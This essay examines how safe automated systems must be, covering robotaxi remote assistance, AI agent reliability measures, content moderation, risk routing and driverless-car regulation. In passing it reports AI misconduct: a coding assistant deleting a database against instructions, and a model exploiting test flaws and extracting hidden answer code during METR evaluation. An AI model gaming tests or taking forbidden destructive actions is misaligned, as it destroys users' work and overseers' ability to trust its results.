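A robotaxi's record of avoiding collisions is largely the result of its own driving. When a child runs into the road, a human answer that takes seconds comes too late, so the car has to brake by itself. Waymo's low crash rate is therefore good evidence about its software, although human advice about where to go may sometimes help a car avoid danger.

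Remote advice can also cause a violation, as it did in Austin when a remote worker's wrong answer sent a stopped car past the school bus. Markey's office says this casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist there, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer about something its software could not determine with confidence.

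A comparison with human drivers should count the car and its remote staff together, since people on the road are exposed to the mistakes of both. But Waymo's 271.3 million miles then reflect a certain level of staffing, and another company that used the same software with half the staff could not assume the same results. Ordinary days also don't show how the service copes when many cars need help at once. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the disruption during the San Francisco blackout seemed to be an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

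Outsiders would need to know how often the cars send requests for help, and how often the staff's replies change what the cars do, to separate the software's performance from the staff's. In July 2026, NHTSA began gathering comments for new federal guidance that will cover remote assistance, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

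## AI agents that do many kinds of work

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions such as running programs, sending emails or buying things. It does whatever its user asks, whereas a robotaxi does one job on streets its developer has chosen. Suppose the owner of the invented chemical plant buys an agent and has it order spare gaskets, rewrite the shift rota and edit the program that controls a pump. Because these tasks are so different, it is hard to say what failure rate the owner should tolerate.

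An agent that does many kinds of work has no fixed operating domain, so nobody can list the conditions in which to test it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents at the company succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. The same agent would therefore succeed in 68% of tasks for a team with four monitoring tasks for every coding task, but in 36% for a team with four coding tasks for every monitoring task.

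There is no agreed unit, such as tasks or hours worked, for calculating an AI agent's failure rate. One failure in 100 tasks is a good record if each task takes a week and a poor one if each takes a minute.

Many errors also go unnoticed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding assistant that deleted a company's database against instructions, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. A company soon notices that its database is gone, but a business that follows bad legal advice may not find out for years that the advice was wrong.

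The owner can avoid some of these problems by approving the agent only for certain tasks, although it then no longer does many kinds of work. For example, an agent that may only order gaskets, for up to £100 at a time, has an operating domain, a unit of exposure and a limit on the damage from each order. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before testing, and adding test runs where results vary or mistakes are more serious.

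### Being able to do a task and doing it every time

An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose it succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, independently. Its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Its chance of succeeding in all *k* attempts, known as pass^k, is *p*^*k*. If *p* = 0.9, an agent given five attempts has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once, but only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five.

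Pass@k is the right measure if someone can easily recognise a good result and discard the rest, as with a program that has to pass a known test. Pass^k matters when every attempt takes effect, as when an agent issues refunds.

For a set of tasks, researchers average these probabilities, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does for pass^k. The same average success rate can then hide very different behaviour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed ones, it compares as follows with an agent that has an even chance on every task:

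| | Even chance on every task | Mixture like GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in six | 98% | 66% |
| Success in all six | 2% | 34% |

The mixture is easier to work with, because the owner can find the tasks that the agent does reliably and give it only those.

More recently, in a test on real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it gets each question either always right or always wrong, to about 91%, if all the questions are equally hard for it.

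Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They scored each task's consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, so the score measures predictability, not success. Consistency remained low in all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An overall score, which also covered robustness and how well the agents judged their own chances of success, improved only slightly over the two years, although the models became much more accurate.

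Five runs give little information about any one task. Even if all five succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 45%. The averages are more reliable because they cover many tasks, but those tasks came from only two benchmarks, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

The tests can also be wrong. Of the airline benchmark's original 50 tasks, 24 contained errors, such as a wrong answer in the key, so an agent could do the job properly and still fail. Rabanser and colleagues left out those 24 tasks.

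They suggest that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. Its usefulness as an assistant is plausible if someone checks its work, although people catch fewer errors than they expect to.

### A task with 100 steps

Agents often take many steps to finish a task, and one mistake can spoil the result. If each of 100 steps independently succeeds 99% of the time, and nobody corrects mistakes, the whole task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). For the task to succeed 99% of the time, each step can fail only 0.01% of the time, a hundredth as often as before.

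An agent completes far more tasks if it can correct its own mistakes. If it corrects 90% of them, it leaves one uncorrected in every 1,000 steps and completes 90% of its tasks. If it corrects 99%, it completes 99% of its tasks, the same as if it had made a hundredth as many mistakes to begin with.

Agents already recover well from visible faults. When Rabanser and colleagues made the agents' tools fail at random 20% of the time, most models kept nearly all of their accuracy. But a broken tool usually returns an error message. An agent that copies the wrong number from a spreadsheet gets no such message and may use the number in every remaining step.

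Mistakes also tend to be related. Suppose they come in groups of ten, because the agent has misread its instructions and keeps acting on the misreading. With the same average of one mistake per 100 steps, about 90% of tasks then have no mistakes, so the 37% calculated for independent mistakes is far too low. But these mistakes are harder to repair, since the agent will probably check its work against the same misreading.

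### METR's time horizons

METR measures how long a task an agent can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs rather than the number of steps. Agents are usually several times faster. Each agent attempts tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to task length. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates.

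In April 2026, the best 50% horizon (the length of task an agent completes half the time) was 17 hours, according to One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the same period. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore shortens the tasks by about three-quarters.

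*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is an update that METR published in November, with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that AI can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. The week is presumably a 50% horizon, meaning the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time.

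For dangerous work, an owner would want to know the 99% horizon. METR doesn't report one because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Extrapolating a curve of METR's type from 17 hours at 50% and four hours at 80% gives a 99% horizon of about eight minutes. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that other reasonable curves can lower a recent model's 50% horizon by up to 35% and double its 80% horizon. With both changes at their largest, the same extrapolation gives nearly four hours.

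Giving an AI agent shorter tasks might not make it much more likely to succeed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for them than two-minute tasks.

Even the 50% horizons are rough estimates. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks available, so there was little evidence of where the model's limit was.

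According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, people in METR's original study failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, while the models had no time limit and failed only if they submitted a wrong answer. METR also bases a task's length on successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that accounting for the failed attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

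Some models also cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited flaws in the tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. An automatic checker can mark a run like this as a success, and a company that relies on such a checker might never learn that the model cheated.

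### Agents on real work

Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark, and errors are also easiest to notice in these tasks. METR's update added some tasks that need judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Agents also do worse on companies' own work. By October 2026, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap exists because an expert who knows the project can finish a task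 much faster than METR's testers, who are new to it. The 16-minute figure also includes Naam's own adjustment for vague or impossible requests.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, including the two most capable, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

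The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for. An agent fails a project if judges consider its result worse than the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports pass rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The 58.7% of projects that Claude Fable 5.2 fails can include work that is usable but slightly worse than the professional's, so this figure is not an error rate in the sense used for valves or cars. A second freelancer as skilled as the first would also fail some of the projects by this definition.

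### Robot failures per shift

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. If that rate applies to each part and the robot handles one part a minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. To average no more than one failure per shift, it would need a success rate of 99.8%.

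Nineteen failures a shift may be tolerable if a part only lands beside its box. A worker who needs two minutes to fix each one would spend 38 minutes of a shift on each robot, and could look after about 12 robots. But if one failure in 1,000 drops a heavy part on somebody's foot, a single robot will injure someone about once every 52 shifts.

General-purpose language models can control robots too, though less reliably. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. At that rate, a robot attempting ten tasks an hour would fail about 31 times in an eight-hour shift. With only 100 episodes, the model's true success rate on these tasks could be anywhere from 51% to 71%, and its rate on other tasks could be quite different.

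### Content moderation

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, and some of them spend their days looking at killings and child abuse. Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed 213 moderators for *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-Being* (2024). More than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and those who saw disturbing material more often were more distressed. A survey can't prove that the material caused the distress, but one would expect this pattern if it did. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by its moderators.

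Moderators also make many mistakes. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that the company's reviewers made the wrong decision in more than 10% of cases.

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi et al., 2025) compared people and AI models at sorting the same videos by whether advertisers would want to appear beside them. On the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsuitable videos found, people scored 0.98 and the best models 0.91. If the two shares are equal, people missed about 2% of the unsuitable videos and the models about 9%. The comparison may favour the human reviewers because people also decided the right answers, and newer models would probably do better.

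People often disagree about whether a platform should remove a post. If six people in ten would remove it and four would keep it, at least four will disagree with whatever the platform decides. Researchers often hide this disagreement by treating the majority's view as correct. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon et al., 2021) examined software that detects toxic comments. The software ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 95% of the time when measured against majority views, but only 73% of the time when measured against individuals' own views. Guessing would give 50%. A platform therefore has to decide whose view counts before it can set an error rate for either people or machines.

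The harm a machine spares moderators depends on which posts it takes over. Suppose a moderator sees 500 posts a day, 25 of them graphic. A machine that removes 250 pieces of spam halves the work, but the moderator still sees every graphic post. One that removes the 20 most obvious graphic posts cuts the work by only 4% but the exposure by 80%. Reducing exposure could justify accepting somewhat more errors from the machine than from the moderator, although those errors harm other people, such as a journalist whose war footage is removed. Some of the exposure also shifts to the people who label examples for the machine. *TIME* reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to label examples for OpenAI's filter.

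### Routing by risk

A platform can let a machine decide the posts for which its estimated risk of error is below a limit, and have people decide the rest. The same method works for an agent that may read files freely but must ask before it deletes one.

Routing works only if the machine's risk estimates separate its mistakes from its successes. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but the models' ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones had not improved on the general tasks.

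Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts a day. The machine decides the 9,000 with an estimated risk below 5%, and is wrong on 1% of them. People decide the other 1,000, which are harder, and are wrong on 10%. Together they make 190 errors a day. If people decided everything and were wrong on 3% of the easy posts, they would make 370.

Then the machine's reliability drifts, perhaps because drug dealers have started using new slang. Its risk estimates stay the same, but it is now wrong on 3% of the posts it decides. The platform can keep the old limit, or lower it so that people see more posts:

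| | Before the drift | Afterwards, same limit | Afterwards, lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts the machine decides | 9,000 | 9,000 | 7,500 |
| Posts for people | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Machine's errors | 90 | 270 | 75 |
| People's errors | 100 | 100 | 145 |
| Total errors | 190 | 370 | 220 |

With the old limit, the drift removes all the benefit of using the machine. The lower limit restores most of it, but if the staff can review only 1,200 posts a day, the backlog grows by 1,300 a day, and harmful posts may stay online while awaiting review.

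*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) analyses this conflict mathematically. In its model, the best policy lowers the limit when the machine becomes less reliable and raises it when the queue grows. The paper also proves that when workload and drift are too high together, no policy can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing forever. The platform then needs more reviewers, fewer posts or a better machine.

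In the model, the manager always knows how reliable the machine currently is, and human errors carry no penalty. Both assumptions matter in practice. To detect drift, the platform could have people recheck a random 200 of the machine's decisions each day. But people get 3% of easy posts wrong, so they would disagree with the machine about 8 times a day before the drift and 12 times after it. Even without drift, there would be 12 or more disagreements on one day in nine. After a week the difference would be clear, with about 55 disagreements without drift and 81 with it, but by then the drift would have caused 1,260 extra errors.

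## How much safer than humans, and when to start

While a regulator waits for a safer machine, people keep doing the job and making mistakes, but releasing the machine earlier exposes the public to one whose failure rate is still uncertain. Regulators therefore have to choose the safety margin and the release date together. Most research on this decision concerns driverless cars.

### RAND's case for an early start

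In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) describes the model they used. The user supplies assumptions, such as how quickly the cars improve and spread, and the model estimates road deaths each year with and without driverless cars.

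The researchers examined 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | 90% safer by 2035 | Little left to make |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
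| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

RAND's *The Enemy of Good* found that, over the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths in any of the futures it modeled, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

A cruder version of the model shows where the saved lives come from. Suppose that without driverless cars, human drivers would kill 40,000 people a year for 50 years. Suppose also that driverless cars' share of miles grows steadily to 80%, taking 40 years if they start out 10% safer than human drivers and 30 years if they start out 90% safer.

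| Policy | Lives saved in 50 years |
|---|---|
| Release now at 10% safer, improving steadily to 90% over 15 years | 840,000 |
| Release now at 10% safer, with no improvement | 96,000 |
| Release after 20 years at 90% safer | 430,000 |
| Release after 5 years at 90% safer | 860,000 |

Under the first policy, only 57,000 of the 840,000 lives are saved in the first 15 years, when there are few driverless cars and they are not yet much safer than human drivers. Early release saves more lives mainly because more people own a driverless car by the time the cars have become very safe.

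The advantage of starting early depends on the cars improving through use. If they never improve, waiting 20 years for much safer cars saves more than four times as many lives. If developers can make the cars 90% safer within five years by testing alone, a short wait does no harm. RAND's result therefore applies to the scenarios its researchers examined, and Kalra and Groves say their model does not predict how fast the cars will improve or spread.

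A regulator has to choose without knowing which row of the table will come true. Suppose the cars will either improve as in the first row or not improve at all, and the alternative to early release is a 20-year wait. Early release then saves more lives on average if the chance of improvement is above about 45%.

Waymo's history is some evidence that a developer can make a car much safer without first selling it to millions of people. Its cars now have 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, after driving a total distance that Americans cover in about 45 minutes. Waymo did need to use public roads, though, and wider use might have revealed rare faults sooner.

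People may also travel more once they no longer have to drive. In *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, Bonnefon imagines cars that are 30% safer and so pleasant that everyone travels twice as far, which raises deaths from seven to ten. With cars that are only 10% safer, deaths rise if people travel more than 11% further. The extra trips have value, but a larger safety margin makes them less likely to increase total deaths.

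Kalra thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than humans and nearly perfect. Kalra and Groves did not conclude that regulators should release the cars as soon as they are slightly better, and a crash could cause a backlash that halts the whole industry. If public anger after an early release keeps the cars off the roads until year 30, when they return 90% safer, they save about 190,000 lives in the crude model. If the cars would otherwise improve as expected, early release still saves more lives on average than a 20-year wait unless the chance of such a backlash is above 63%.

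(RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and had worked on Google's driverless car, and said that this had no influence on the report.)

### The case for ten times safer

Koopman thinks developers should aim much higher, at a car they expect to be 100 times as safe as a human driver. He thinks wrong predictions and unexpectedly risky conditions could easily reduce that to ten times as safe. The remaining margin allows for how people will react. Customers overrate their own driving, the press reports every robotaxi crash, and a lawsuit over one defect can affect a whole fleet. An early crash may also happen through bad luck.

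He compares this to the safety factors that engineers use for structures. Doubling the steel in a structure should let it hold roughly twice the load, but a developer can't make software safer just by adding more code, because twice as many lines mostly means twice as many faults.

In June 2026, an American organisation founded by people whose relatives had died or suffered serious injuries in traffic proposed a tenfold requirement. Families for Safe Streets' *Families Impacted by Traffic Crashes Set the AV Safety Agenda* (2026) lists Koopman among the contributors. The "Gain & Guard Rule", as Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always* sets it out, has two parts that a company must meet before full commercial deployment:

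1. **Gain.** Its cars have at least ten times fewer deaths, injuries and crashes than human drivers, averaged over all the operating domains in which they may drive and weighted by exposure.
2. **Guard.** Their rates are no higher than those of human drivers in any single operating domain.

Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), a review by a contributor to the proposal, argues that Waymo already meets the Gain requirement. Waymo's own figures don't support this. Ten times fewer means a 90% reduction, which Waymo exceeds for serious injuries but not for injuries overall.

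To meet the tenfold requirement on injuries, Waymo could have had at most 102 injury crashes, but it had 183. Rear-end crashes made up 88 of those, and in most of them another driver had probably hit the Waymo. A company may therefore struggle to cut injuries tenfold while people drive the cars behind its own.

The Guard requirement prevents a company from hiding dangerous driving in one district behind a good average. It is hard to enforce for deaths because a single district has too few of them to prove much. Changing Lanes suggests judging each domain by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations, which are common enough to measure. That would make the requirement workable, although a district's injury record can't rule out a rare fault that kills.

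The obvious objection to a tenfold requirement, which RAND makes, is that a car five times as safe as a human driver would save lives now. Families for Safe Streets would allow such cars in supervised pilots, and its example thresholds for these pilots are two and four times as safe as humans. How many lives this saves depends on the size of the pilots. Suppose cars five times as safe could take over 10% of American driving, but the regulator limits them to 1%. They would prevent about 320 deaths a year instead of 3,200. Supporters of the limit can answer that it gives developers a strong reason to improve, and that a fleet is hard to withdraw once millions of people depend on it.

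Their main argument, however, is that the present level of harm is a bad standard. In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, Marco Conner, the organisation's policy counsel, likens it to judging a seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt. Conner wants the requirement to rise eventually to 100 times, and notes that commercial flying is up to 1,000 times safer per passenger mile than driving. Aviation shows how safe transport can become under strict rules. But a passenger who can't take a robotaxi will usually take a car with a human driver, so a regulator deciding whether to hold back a robotaxi has to weigh the risk of human driving.

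### Which part of the margin can shrink

A regulator may want a margin because the evidence is thin, or because it wants fewer people to die than die now. More data can reduce a margin of the former kind. Suppose a fleet must show with 95% confidence either that it is no worse than human drivers or that it is ten times as safe:

| Crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance | Most crashes allowed to show "no worse" | Most crashes allowed to show "ten times as safe" |
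|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (100% fewer) | Impossible to show |
| 10 | 4 (60% fewer) | Impossible to show |
| 100 | 83 (17% fewer) | 4 (96% fewer) |
| 1,000 | 947 (5% fewer) | 83 (92% fewer) |

A fleet with little data needs an almost perfect record to show that it matches human drivers, but 5% fewer crashes is enough once it has plenty of data. More data also makes it easier to show that a fleet is ten times as safe, because chance matters less. The fleet must still have at least 90% fewer crashes than human drivers to meet that standard.

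The two published estimates of the human injury-crash rate in San Francisco differ by a factor of more than five, and only better records of human driving, not more miles driven by the fleets, can narrow that gap. Most of Koopman's factor for wrong predictions should therefore shrink as fleets build up mileage and researchers improve the benchmarks. The factor for public reaction depends on how people feel about the cars, which more miles may or may not change.

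### How much safety people ask for

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China to estimate indirectly how much safer driverless cars should be. One group judged the risks of ordinary traffic and another the risks of driverless traffic. Each person saw a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and said whether they could accept each one. The researchers then compared the risks that equal shares of the two groups accepted. By this measure, driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars.

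Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. Half of them accepted a yearly death risk of 1 in 100,000 from human drivers but only about 1 in 450,000 from driverless cars. Averaged over different levels of acceptance, driverless cars had to be 5.5 times as safe as human drivers for deaths, 4 times for injuries and 3.5 times for property damage to be equally accepted.

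They then asked South Korean students about a taxi ride. On a scale from 1 to 10, willingness to ride averaged 6.1 for a human driver of average safety and 4.6 for an equally safe driverless taxi. Another 120 students read that the driverless taxi was five times as safe, and their willingness to ride in it did not differ significantly from willingness to ride with the human driver. But a modest difference could easily go undetected in a group that small, and these students still felt more fear about the driverless taxi.

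In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked a representative sample of 1,745 Americans for the lowest level of safety at which they would ride in an Uber or Lyft. Half were asked about a driverless car and half about a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

The participants also rated their own driving. The median answer was that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The more highly they rated themselves, the safer they wanted the car to be. Psychologists call people's tendency to overrate themselves the better-than-average effect.

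Some of this confidence may be justified. In the invented country where impaired drivers raise the average to 1.5 crashes per million miles, every sober driver has only one and is a third safer than average. Most drivers can therefore be right that they are safer than average, though hardly by 66%. But only half can be safer than the median driver. In a second survey, which covered 896 Americans, the median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers.

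Overconfidence in their own driving does not fully explain how much safety people demand from driverless cars. In an experiment with 1,925 people, Shariff and colleagues told half of them that most people think they drive better than average. Those people rated themselves lower, at the 61st percentile instead of the 73rd, and asked for less safety from human drivers, but not detectably less from driverless cars.

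Another explanation is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a person. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make errors were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. People may react similarly to self-driving cars, since Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people judged a crash more serious when one was involved.

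Shariff and colleagues add that people react especially badly when something meant to protect them causes harm. In one experiment they cite, people preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. If a vaccine's failure and the harm it causes are equally bad, people accepted almost twice the risk to avoid being harmed by the vaccine.

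Newer surveys also find much more trust in human drivers. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that 61% of 1,112 Americans chose a car driven by an average person, 11% a driverless car and 12% "no difference". In a Gallup survey, 58% thought American roads would be safest with all or mostly human-operated cars, and 19% with driverless ones. In Britain, Opinium found that 71% would choose a taxi with a human driver and 8% a driverless one.

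Few of these people have any experience with driverless cars, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (February 2026). In a survey of 8,567 people by the TBD National Center, those who had ridden in one were about three times as likely as those who had not to feel comfortable riding alone or walking near one. Riding may have reassured them, or people who were already comfortable may have been more willing to try it.

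DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* used the stricter British baseline of a competent and careful driver. 37% of people would use a driverless car that was as safe as that driver, 57% would use one that was slightly safer, and three-quarters would use one that was much safer.

### Should these demands bind a regulator?

A survey about riding in driverless cars is only indirect evidence about whether the cars should be allowed on the road. People who want a car to be five times as safe as a human driver can refuse to ride in one that isn't. A sober driver would be right to refuse a car only 10% safer than the average driver, but that is no reason to forbid the car to someone who would otherwise drive drunk.

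People outside a driverless car cannot refuse the risk it poses, so their opinions should count for more. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a finding that pedestrians and cyclists view driverless cars more favourably than drivers do. It also notes that researchers mostly ask people how risky they find driverless cars, but much less often how risky they find the human drivers around them.

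People's stated limits would also rule out human driving if they were applied consistently. The death rate on South Korean roads was more than eight times the rate that half of the participants accepted from human drivers. Liu and colleagues say regulators should not use their figures immediately, partly because a strict rule would keep the cars from getting the experience they need to become safer. Shariff and colleagues think policymakers should take the public's less rational biases into account but resist them.

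A good reason to take the surveys into account is the risk of a backlash, which a regulator can weigh alongside other risks. The surveys are only indirect evidence of that risk, because people may not act on their answers. Waymo gives about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California, even though most Americans still tell pollsters that they trust human drivers more. A regulator also owes people a published explanation of the risks it imposes on them, but that doesn't oblige it to adopt whatever number a survey produces.

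### Starting small

A company can begin with a few cars and expand as evidence accumulates, as in the "confidence bootstrapping" that Bishop and colleagues propose. In the crude version of RAND's model, early release does badly if the cars never improve, but a regulator who can stop the expansion doesn't have to wait 50 years to learn that they aren't improving.

Suppose a software fault causes one serious injury per million miles, about five times the human rate. The company has agreed to pause after the second serious injury in the first ten million miles. Each car drives 200 miles a day and makes one passenger trip for every eight miles. After the second injury, it takes a week to confirm the facts and stop the cars:

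| | 100 cars | 4,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until the second injury | 100 days | 2.5 days |
| Passenger trips by then | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Further trips during the week's delay | 17,500 | 700,000 |
| Further serious injuries, on average | 0.14 | 5.6 |

Both fleets expose passengers to the fault on about 250,000 trips before anyone has reason to act. The small fleet then adds few trips, while the large one exposes them on almost four times as many trips before it stops. Nobody counts the pedestrians and other road users who also face the fault.

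The limit of two injuries must also be one that safe cars rarely reach. A fleet ten times as safe as human drivers has a 2% chance of reaching it within ten million miles. A fleet only as safe as human drivers has a 62% chance, so the limit suits a regulator who wants cars to be clearly safer than human drivers before the fleet grows.

Starting small doesn't help with very rare faults. If a fault kills one person per 100 million miles, passengers take an average of 12.5 million eight-mile trips for every death, and the company will have expanded long before the first death.

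Each stage also has to resemble the next. According to Understanding Robots, Zoox drives passengers in Las Vegas only between fixed destinations such as hotels and the airport. A good safety record on those trips is weak evidence of how safely it would drive in the rest of the city.

Before starting a staged rollout, a company should set out what record would allow it to expand, what would make it pause and what would make it withdraw. If it chooses these limits after a crash, it can easily find reasons not to count that crash. Publishing the limits along with mileage and crashes lets outsiders check whether the company keeps to them. Families for Safe Streets would also have regulators review, suspend or revoke a company's permission to operate if its vehicles persistently break traffic laws, even if nobody has been hurt. Violations such as passing a stopped school bus are far more common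 than deaths, so a rule based on them can work while a fleet is still small.

In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities, saying it needed to fix how its cars operated around construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, so the company seems to have acted there on a warning sign before a reported crash. That makes sense on freeways, where a mistake at high speed can kill. Waymo removed freeways from its cars' operating domain but kept the cars running on other streets. To judge whether Waymo paused early enough, outsiders would need to know what its staff had seen, when, and what limit they had set.

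### Who gives permission

Companies tend to release self-driving cars too early because they earn money from the cars while other people bear some of the harm. Regulators tend to approve them too late. A regulator that approves a dangerous car gets the blame for its victims, but hardly anyone blames it for the people who die while it delays a safe one.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall after release. NHTSA can also exempt vehicles that don't meet federal safety standards, for example because they lack ordinary controls. According to RAND, exemptions have been limited to 2,500 vehicles a year, and the industry has sought more. One proposal would raise the limit to 100,000 at once, and another would raise it to 25,000 at first and then further in later years.

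States decide who may operate autonomous vehicles on their roads. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment. In June 2025, 30 operators held the first permit, 6 the second and 3 the third, according to SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*. A 2025 Texas law also requires state authorisation but lets companies certify their own compliance, as FOX 4's *Poll* explains. A company can therefore be at different stages in two states, as Tesla is in Texas and California.

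In the European Union, a manufacturer needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a fully automated vehicle, and the other member states recognise that approval. National and local authorities can still decide where a driverless service may run.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act also leaves the decision to the government. According to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, each authorised vehicle must have a company that answers for how it drives and has continuing duties to keep it safe. The government will monitor vehicles both before release and in use. But the size of the safety margin is still undecided. In a study for the department, Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues note that the "careful and competent" standard still lacks a clear definition, so an applicant can't yet know what crash rate would be low enough.
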